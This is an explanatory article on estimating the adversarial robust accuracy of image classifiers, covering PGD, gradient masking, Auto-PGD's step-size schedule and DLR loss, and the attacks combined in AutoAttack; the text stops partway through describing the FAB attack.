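# Estimating adversarial robust accuracy with fixed-setting attack ensembles

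## What robust accuracy is and why attacks can only overestimate it

An image classifier can label almost every photograph in a test set correctly and still fail on copies that differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every small change allowed by a stated set of rules. Nobody can compute this number exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which search for an allowed change that makes the network mislabel each input. The estimate is the share of inputs for which the search fails. A poor search misses changes that would cause mislabelling, so the estimate is too high. Many published defences reported good results because their robust accuracy was overestimated in this way. Since 2020 the usual remedy has been a group of attacks with settings fixed in advance, of which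 AutoAttack is the best known.

### Classifiers, perturbations and threat models

A classifier takes an input $x$ and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. For an image, $x$ is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. An adversarial example is an input $x+\delta$ that is close to a correctly labelled input $x$ but that the classifier gets wrong. The difference $\delta$ is called the perturbation.

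*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example. Shifting each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, up or down according to GoogLeNet's gradient, changed the network's classification to "gibbon". The paper explains this using a unit that computes a weighted sum of $d$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m d$, so the total effect of a tiny change per pixel grows with the number of pixels.

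The size of $\delta$ needs a measure, and most work uses the $\ell_p$ norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length, and with $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute changes. As $p$ grows, the largest term dominates the sum, so the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The $\ell_0$ "norm" is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

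The radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm that a perturbation may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust image classifiers, uses the radii common in the literature. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 in $\ell_2$; for ImageNet, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 4/255. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The $\ell_2$ radius limits the perturbation's overall length. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over them changes each by only about 2.3 steps, but an attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels.

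The norm and radius are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming a white-box attacker in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences. They follow the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on a secret design. They concede that norm-bounded perturbations match real attacks poorly, but defend the convention because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

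### From the definition to a pair of bounds

Write $f_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$, and $\Delta$ for the set of allowed perturbations. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, robust accuracy is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The zero perturbation belongs to $\Delta$, so $R$ never exceeds ordinary accuracy.

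Robust accuracy is hard to compute because of the words "for every" in its definition. Random trials can't settle the question because they easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. Exact methods exist for networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly determine whether that case contains an adversarial example. But 300 units give up to $2^{300}$ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids many of the case splits and proved properties of networks of that size, which are tiny compared with those used for image recognition. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified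 Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that a single input can still take a few hours.

Better engineering will not remove the obstacle altogether. Katz and colleagues argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) covers the case closest to practice, the search for the worst perturbation inside a box, which is the region an $\ell_\infty$ radius defines. Approximation is also hard in general. Weng and colleagues proved for the $\ell_1$ norm that, unless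 P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation's size to within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of neurons. These are all worst-case results, so a particular trained network may be easier to verify, and work on exact solvers continues, for instance in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) for convolutional networks.

An attack $A$ replaces "for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$" with "for every $\delta$ that $A$ tries". If it finds an error, one more forward pass confirms the fact and the input is certainly not robust. If it finds none, nothing follows, because the input may be robust or the attack may have missed. Counting all such inputs as robust gives a figure $R_A$ that can be too high but never too low. Certification comes from the other side: it proves for some inputs that no harmful perturbation exists and counts only those. Hence, on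 any given set of test inputs,

$$R_{\text{certified}}\ \le\ R\ \le\ R_A.$$

Certified figures often lie far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained for certification. Croce and colleagues therefore report only upper bounds, which are typically much tighter, although nothing in the inequality limits how loose an upper bound can be.

Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lower of two estimates is always the better one, and adding an attack can never make the estimate worse. Suppose two attacks each break 30 of 100 inputs, with 10 inputs in common. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they break 50 inputs and give 50%. The 2019 guidelines therefore recommend taking the worst outcome for each input across all attacks before averaging, rather than averaging each attack separately and reporting the lowest mean.

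### Projected gradient descent

Most evaluations rely on projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. The predicted class itself gives a search no direction, since it stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. PGD climbs a smooth substitute instead, usually the cross-entropy loss $L=-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius the update is

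$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)$$

with step size $\eta$ and projection $P$. One run goes as follows.

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the radius.
2. Run the network forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
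4. Project: pull back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or has left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until the prediction is wrong or the iterations run out.

In $\ell_2$ the step follows the gradient itself, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than $\varepsilon$. A restart is a new run from another random point. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case with a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. If we count each forward or backward pass for one input as one query, an iteration uses two queries, and 100 iterations from each of five starting points use about 1,000.

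This version is untargeted, so it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $t$ and descends the loss for $t$, so the plus sign before the step becomes a minus, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows for the one-step method. Although the untargeted problem is easier in theory, Carlini and colleagues observe that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that an untargeted run misses, because lowering confidence in the right class is not the same as raising confidence in a particular wrong one. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine runs instead of one.

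The user has to choose the step size, the number of iterations and the number of restarts. A very small step leaves the search close to its starting point, and a very large one makes it jump back and forth across the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think these choices would matter little, because when they ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from normally trained networks and from networks after adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples produced by PGD, but other defences behaved quite differently.

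### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that leads towards errors. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. The effect is like a staircase, which rises even though its slope is zero almost everywhere.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design produces this effect. Some contain an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding. For these, they ran the forward pass normally and used a smooth approximation of the operation in the backward pass. Other defences add randomness, which makes the gradient from a single random draw misleading, so they averaged the gradient over many draws to get a usable direction. Others run a long computation before classifying, such as an optimisation loop that "cleans" the image, and the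 gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through the loop. For these, they either approximated the backward pass or rewrote the problem in other variables.

Five signs can reveal gradient masking. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, although the stronger method should win. Random sampling may find errors that PGD misses. Attack success may fail to rise with the radius, or fail to reach 100% when the radius is unlimited. Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not cover every case, but later authors began to treat their absence as proof that gradients were not masked. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), who worked on defences that inject random noise, reject that use of the list in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

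### Why evaluations went wrong before 2020

Defensive distillation was an early case of overestimated robustness. This training method had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. The defence had made adversarial examples harder for particular algorithms to find but had not removed them.

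Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the defenders had chosen. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone. The defenders' own results already contained a warning sign, since adversarial examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack had. Another defence drops neurons at random. Its original evaluation used only one gradient step, and its accuracy fell to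 0% under the new attack.

Two of the nine defences withstood the attacks, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, at 47% robust accuracy. The study does not show that a fixed attack would have exposed the other seven, because experts built its adaptive attacks by hand for one defence at a time. Re-implementing the defences took the team five times as long as attacking them.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, provide cleaner evidence on settings, because they kept PGD and changed only its numbers. One of their subjects was logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a model trained this way scored 70.6% under default PGD with 40 iterations. A larger step and 200 iterations gave 39.0%, and 10,000 random starts gave 5.0%. An adversarially trained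 model under the same three attacks went from 95.2% to 92.7% and 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 16/255, the choice of settings even decided which defence came out ahead:

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (Mosbach and colleagues) | 10 iterations, step 2/255, 1 start | 400 iterations, step 4/255, 1 start | 400 iterations, step 4/255, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
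| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The weak attack overestimated robust accuracy more for the model with the distorted loss surface, so it ranked the worse defence first. An overestimate of the same size for every model would have preserved the ranking. Correcting the error took far more computation. Running 200 iterations from 10,000 starts requires about four million queries for an image on which every attempt fails, compared with 80 for the default.

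Much of the overestimation arises because researchers test their own defences. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that its defence raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%. Four months later, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported an attack under the same threat model that reduced accuracy to 0.6%. Lack of expertise is not a plausible explanation, since Kurakin and Goodfellow soon co-wrote the 2019 guidelines. Because one successful attack is enough to break a defence, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, and after months of work it is tempting to take a failed attack as evidence that the defence works.

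In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to try as hard as they can to break their own defenses. They recommend using different kinds of attacks, random starts, and a search over step sizes, and checking that doubling the iterations does not lower robust accuracy further. They state that running existing attacks with default settings is not enough, and that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation.

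Taken literally, this advice means that no fixed procedure can be the final test of a defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, agree and present their fixed procedure as a minimal test. But they argue that advice which depends on judgement gives uneven results, since even papers that tried to follow the guidelines had published robust accuracy figures that were too high.

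A practical estimator must need no tuning, so that its result does not depend on the skill or bias of the person running it. It must also use little enough compute to run routinely on whole test sets, which rules out 10,000 restarts per image, although a real attacker can use more. Finally, its estimate must be close to the true robust accuracy. This requirement is the hardest to check because nobody knows the true value for most networks of interest.

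## Controlled comparisons of step sizes and losses: how Auto-PGD removes tuning

Most evaluations already relied on PGD, so Croce and Hein first asked why it sometimes fails so badly. They blamed its usual fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. They proposed Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. They also proposed replacing cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that does not change when the logits are shifted or rescaled. Their experiments vary the step size method and the loss separately to show how much each one matters.

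### The trouble with a fixed step

A fixed step size can keep a search from converging, even on a simple function. Suppose a search tries to maximise $-|x|$, which peaks at 0, and starts from 0.3 with a step of 1. It moves to −0.7, then back to 0.3, and repeats this forever. The step size alone causes the failure, since the function has no other peak where the search could get stuck. A smaller step would end closer to the peak but take longer to get there. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) makes the more general point that PGD's steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, because PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient.

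Croce and Hein found that, on real networks, the loss under a fixed step size stops rising after a few iterations. Only extremely small steps avoid this plateau, and they end with no better results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of a PGD attack's strength, although papers often quote it as one. PGD also keeps the same step size whether the user allows 20 iterations or 1,000, and whether the loss is rising or oscillating.

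Some evaluations still use poorly chosen step sizes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for network security data, follows up an odd earlier result in which PGD was weaker than the one-step fast gradient sign method. The conventional step of 0.01 was the weakest setting tested, and PGD was stronger than the one-step attack only with steps of 0.05 or more.

### How Auto-PGD works

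Auto-PGD starts with large steps that explore the whole allowed set, and shortens them when progress slows. For an $\ell_\infty$ radius, one iteration computes an ordinary PGD step and then blends it with the previous move:

$$z^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=P\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big)$$

The second term in the blend, called momentum, damps oscillation. Suppose a pixel value has just moved from the bottom of its allowed range, $-\varepsilon$, to the top, $+\varepsilon$, and the gradient now points down. With a long enough step, plain PGD would send it back to $-\varepsilon$. Auto-PGD takes three quarters of that move and adds a quarter of the previous one, which puts the value at $\varepsilon-1.5\varepsilon+0.5\varepsilon=0$, in the middle of the range.

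The first step size is $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the allowed range. From then on the algorithm reviews the step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the run, and each later interval is 3% of the run shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If $d_j$ is the length of interval $j$ as a share of the run, then $d_1=0.22$ and

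$$d_{j+1}=\max(d_j-0.03,\ 0.06).$$

In a run of $N$ iterations, checkpoint $j$ falls at iteration $N(d_1+\dots+d_j)$, rounded up. With 100 iterations the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. (Croce and Hein call this fraction $\rho$.)
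2. The last checkpoint left the step size alone, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

At iteration 22, for example, the step size drops from $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ unless at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects cycles. If the loss rises for four steps and then falls all the way back on the fifth, 80% of the steps are successful but the search makes no overall progress.

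After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far, because short steps are only useful near a good candidate. The tests that decide when to halve the step size reuse loss values already computed, so each iteration takes two queries, the same as in plain PGD.

The source code of Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, applies the two conditions to each image separately, so step sizes can differ within a batch. It also saves any misclassified image it finds, even if another point has a higher loss. Its default is 10 iterations from one starting point, whereas Croce and Hein used 100 iterations in their tests. "Auto-PGD" results in two papers can therefore come from very different amounts of searching.

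### Do the built-in numbers need tuning?

Auto-PGD still contains constants, such as 0.75, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06. Fixing them helps only if the same values work well on models other than those used to choose them.

Croce and Hein first compared Auto-PGD with PGD on adversarially trained models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images and the cross-entropy loss. PGD had the same momentum term and ran for 1,000 iterations with each of seven step sizes, from $2\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/100$. Auto-PGD ran with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. At every budget, it reached a higher loss than PGD did with any fixed step size, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because the checkpoints came later and the exploration lasted longer.

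Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, later tested the checkpoint constants in an attack that uses Auto-PGD's step-size rule with a different search direction. They searched automatically for better constants on five CIFAR-10 models, and the values they chose moved the first checkpoint from iteration 22 to iteration 43. None of the settings they listed changed any model's robust accuracy by more than 0.3 percentage points. The original constants were therefore nearly as good as tuned ones on these models, though five similar networks are a small sample.

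The step size may not have to adapt to each image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD with momentum and a preset schedule that smoothly shrinks the step from $2\varepsilon$ to 0 over 100 iterations. Judging by name and ordinary accuracy, seven of their CIFAR-10 models appear to be ones that Croce and Hein had also tested. With cross-entropy, the preset schedule gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of Auto-PGD's on all seven, even though Auto-PGD had five restarts. This comparison is not a controlled test because the results come from two papers, but it suggests that on ordinary models most of the gain comes from starting with long steps and ending with short ones, and that the exact rule for shortening them matters less.

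### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

No step-size rule can help if the gradient is zero. In terms of the logits $z_i$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_y=-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating it, and using the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

$$\nabla_xL=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,(\nabla_xz_i-\nabla_xz_y).$$

Each wrong class pulls the search towards itself with a strength equal to its probability. Now multiply all the logits by a constant $\alpha>0$. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network makes exactly the same predictions and has exactly the same adversarial examples. The probabilities do change, however. For a correctly classified input,

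$$p_i\le e^{-\alpha(z_y-z_i)}\quad\text{for every wrong class } i,$$

so every term in the gradient shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows. The extra factor of $\alpha$ that comes from differentiating the scaled logits is far too small to make up for this.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so tiny gradients would not stop it in exact arithmetic. But networks usually run in single precision, where the smallest positive number is about $10^{-45}$. Anything much smaller becomes zero, which leaves PGD no sign to follow. The probability of a wrong class becomes zero when its logit is about 104 below that of the true class.

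Take a network with three classes and logits (10, 6, 2), where the first class is the true one:

| Logits | True-class probability, single precision | Runner-up's probability, single precision | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 6, 2) | 0.982 | 0.018 | −4 | −0.5 |
| (100, 60, 20) | 1 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | −40 | −0.5 |
| (1000, 600, 200) | 1 | 0 | −400 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the runner-up's exact probability is about $10^{-174}$, which rounds to zero in single precision, so the whole cross-entropy gradient is zero and PGD does not move. In the middle row, the true-class probability already rounds to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower the true-class logit and leaves only the part that raises the others.

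Croce and Hein showed the effect on a real defence, a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues trained in 2019 by controlling the position of its decision boundaries. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy at a radius of 0.031 on 1,000 test images. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant doesn't change any prediction, but it was enough to give a much lower and more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

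Results on the full test set separate the two faults. The network's ordinary accuracy is 81.30%. With cross-entropy, six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD all gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. Auto-PGD's figure fell to about 40% with the margin loss and about 44% with DLR.

Cross-entropy can also be repaired by rescaling the logits. Yu and colleagues tested a version that divides the logits by the current gap between the top two and treats that gap as a constant when differentiating. The three sets of logits in the table all become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), so the probabilities no longer depend on the scale. On the same network, under their preset step schedule, ordinary cross-entropy gave 79.12% and the rescaled version 40.15%. They also derived a scaling factor that minimizes rounding error at every iteration, but this refinement changed the result by less than 0.2 points on each of their models.

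### The margin loss and the DLR loss

Carlini and Wagner had already noticed vanishing gradients in their 2016 work, and their alternative skips the softmax altogether. It is usually called the margin loss, or CW loss:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x,y)=-z_y+\max_{i\neq y}z_i$$

This loss is the score of the highest-scoring wrong class minus the score of the true class. It is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it doesn't, so raising it leads directly towards an error. A high cross-entropy loss doesn't guarantee an error, because the true class can have a fairly low probability and still be the most likely.

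Croce and Hein objected that the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. A constant factor does little harm in practice, because it multiplies the loss and its gradient by the same number, which changes neither the signs of the gradient nor which of two loss values is larger. A positive factor $s(x)$ that varies with the input is more serious. It leaves the network's predictions unchanged, but the gradient of the margin loss also reflects how $s$ changes, and may lead the search towards a smaller $s$ instead of a misclassification.

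The DLR loss removes both kinds of scaling by dividing one difference of logits by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin loss. In the denominator, $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. Adding a constant to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive factor scales both equally, so neither operation changes the loss. For the logits (10, 6, 2), with the first class correct, the loss is $(6-10)/(10-2)=-0.5$, and it stays at −0.5 if the logits are multiplied by 10 or 100. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive only for a misclassified one. The denominator has to use the third-largest logit because, with the second-largest, the loss would equal −1 for every correctly classified input and have zero gradient.

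To push the network towards a particular wrong class $t$, Croce and Hein used a targeted form:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The fourth logit similarly keeps the loss from becoming constant, since the old denominator would cancel the numerator if $t$ were the third-ranked class. The formula therefore needs at least four classes. With logits (10, 6, 2, 0), the loss is −4/9 when $t$ is the second-ranked class and −8/9 when it is the third, whose logit is further below the top one.

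The division makes the DLR loss spend part of its gradient on lowering the third class, which does nothing to change the prediction. At (10, 6, 2), the margin loss follows $\nabla z_2-\nabla z_1$, raising the runner-up and lowering the true class. The DLR loss follows $2\nabla z_2-\nabla z_1-\nabla z_3$, up to a constant factor, so half of its downward push falls on the third class. At (10, 2.1, 2), almost all of the downward push falls there. This share shrinks to zero as the runner-up catches up with the true class, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction close to an error.

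### Tests on 43 models

The main comparison covered the 43 deterministic $\ell_\infty$ models in Croce and Hein's study, most of them from recent papers on defences. For each loss, they ran six versions of PGD, using step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD and all six versions had 100 iterations and five restarts. Of the six, PGD with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ performed best on average.

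| Croce and Hein, 43 models | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust accuracy, best PGD version | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Average robust accuracy, Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six PGD versions | 32 | 37 | 35 |

The last row compares one run of Auto-PGD with the best of six PGD versions on each model. This is a demanding test, because a user would have to run all six to get the best result. On the six $\ell_2$ models in the study, Auto-PGD was again best on four or five, depending on the loss, but the choice of loss hardly mattered.

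Changing the step-size rule lowered average robust accuracy by one or two points, while changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.5. A handful of models account for most of the 5.5-point drop. One CIFAR-10 network, from a paper by Pang and colleagues on alternatives to softmax cross-entropy in training, had a robust accuracy of 85.58% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and less than 1% with either of the other losses. That network alone contributes about two of the 5.5 points. On many ordinary models the losses give similar results, and cross-entropy sometimes gives the lowest robust accuracy. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Auto-PGD gave 44.56% with cross-entropy and about 46% with DLR.

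### Where a fixed step of 2ε does better

Auto-PGD had its clearest defeats on models for which the best fixed step was the extreme one, $2\varepsilon$. The table gives robust accuracies under cross-entropy for six CIFAR-10 models, using PGD without momentum:

| Defence (Croce and Hein) | $\varepsilon/10$ | $\varepsilon/4$ | $2\varepsilon$ | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
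| Ensemble trained for diversity, with adversarial training | 7.27% | 5.96% | 17.23% | 3.53% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 69.36% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.63% | 69.10% | 61.03% | 67.77% |
| Atzmon and colleagues' network | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |

No fixed step size works well for every model. A step of $2\varepsilon$ is the worst choice for adversarial training and the diverse ensemble, but it beats the smaller steps by eight to ten points for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training. Someone who tuned PGD on the first two models and used it on the other three would overestimate their robustness without any warning. Auto-PGD is best or tied for best on three of the six models and is never the sole worst, but it trails the $2\varepsilon$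 step by five to seven points on the other three.

A step of $2\varepsilon$ can move every pixel value to one end of its allowed range from any position, so PGD with this step jumps between far corners of the allowed set and hardly climbs the loss surface at all. Croce and Hein describe it as an informed random search. They conclude that these defences probably mask gradients, distorting the loss surface so much that following the gradient uphill no longer works. Auto-PGD also starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, but it halves the step at iteration 22 unless three quarters of its moves have raised the loss. On a rugged surface few runs are likely to meet that condition, so the search probably settles around a mediocre point too early. If $2\varepsilon$ beats every smaller step, that is a reason to suspect gradient masking and distrust all the figures.

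Even the results with step size $2\varepsilon$ were far too high. For the model with bilateral adversarial training, PGD with this step size gave a robust accuracy of 61.03% with cross-entropy and 35.15% with DLR, and the full AutoAttack ensemble gave 26.93%. An evaluator who chose the best step size but kept cross-entropy would still have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 34 points.

### Is DLR better than the margin loss?

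Croce and Hein preferred DLR because it failed less badly than the margin loss. When they compared the best result with each loss on each model, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The largest gap was on the same bilaterally trained model, where the lowest robust accuracy was 56.71% with the margin loss and 35.15% with DLR. A scale that varies between inputs would produce this kind of gap, but nobody has shown that it is the cause here.

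Later tests, mostly on adversarially trained models without obvious masking, favour the margin loss. Yu and colleagues compared it with DLR under their preset schedule, and it gave a lower robust accuracy on all 30 of their models, usually by less than a point. In 2024, Yamamura and colleagues used Auto-PGD itself on 30 robust models, and the margin loss gave the lower robust accuracy on 28 of them, by at most 0.6 points.

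Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, isolated the effect of the denominator by attacking one model on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the plain difference $z_t-z_y$ and six rescaled versions of it, using 20 iterations of PGD for each. The plain difference broke 5,219 images, more than any rescaled version. Targeted DLR came sixth of the seven with 5,078, and the plain difference had missed only two of those. The wasted push on lower-ranked classes would explain this shortfall.

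DLR weakens the attack by a fraction of a percentage point on most well-behaved models, but strengthens it by much more on some models with masked gradients. This makes it a sensible choice for an attack that has to run unchanged on defences its designers have never seen. AutoAttack pairs it with a cross-entropy run and two attacks of other kinds.

Using both losses in one run can make Auto-PGD stronger without making it slower. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, computed the initial gradient from cross-entropy and used DLR for the rest of the run. On a CIFAR-10 network with an ordinary accuracy of 92.44%, measured robust accuracy was 70.28% with cross-entropy, 68.23% with DLR and 67.67% with the mixture, each in about 275 seconds. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy was less effective,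 at 69.55%. Targeted DLR lowered the figure to 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds, because it runs once for each target class.

Changing the direction of each step can also improve Auto-PGD. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) kept Auto-PGD's step-size rule and the margin loss but replaced the gradient with a conjugate gradient, which gives more weight to earlier search directions. With five restarts each, the new attack broke more images than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models, with nearly the same computation per iteration. On CIFAR-100, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.0 points on 16 of 17 models. Auto-PGD found most of its adversarial examples early and few afterward, while the new attack kept finding more and switched more often between wrong classes. On about three quarters of the 64 models, one run of the new attack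 did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD.

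## The four attacks in AutoAttack and how they are combined

Auto-PGD works only if following the gradient of its loss leads to misclassified inputs. Croce and Hein therefore combined it with two existing attacks. The Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack uses gradients but has no loss function or step size. Square Attack uses no gradients. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack in that order, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail.

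### FAB: following the decision boundary

PGD and Auto-PGD search for any error within a given radius. FAB is a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Croce and Hein (2019) designed FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* so that one run would give robust accuracy at every radius. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has norm 0.02, the image counts as broken at every radius from 0.02 upwards.

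For a wrong class $t$, let $g(x)=z_t(x)-z_y(x)$ be the logit of $t$ minus the logit of the true class $y$. It is negative when the true class has the higher logit of the two, and zero on the decision boundary between them. FAB treats $g$ as linear near the current point, which approximates the boundary by a hyperplane. One iteration from the point $x^{(k)}$, with original image $x$, goes as follows.

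1. Compute $g$ and its gradient at $x^{(k)}$. The approximate boundary is the set of points $u$ with $g(x^{(k)})+\langle\nabla g(x^{(k)}),\,u-x^{(k)}\rangle=0$.
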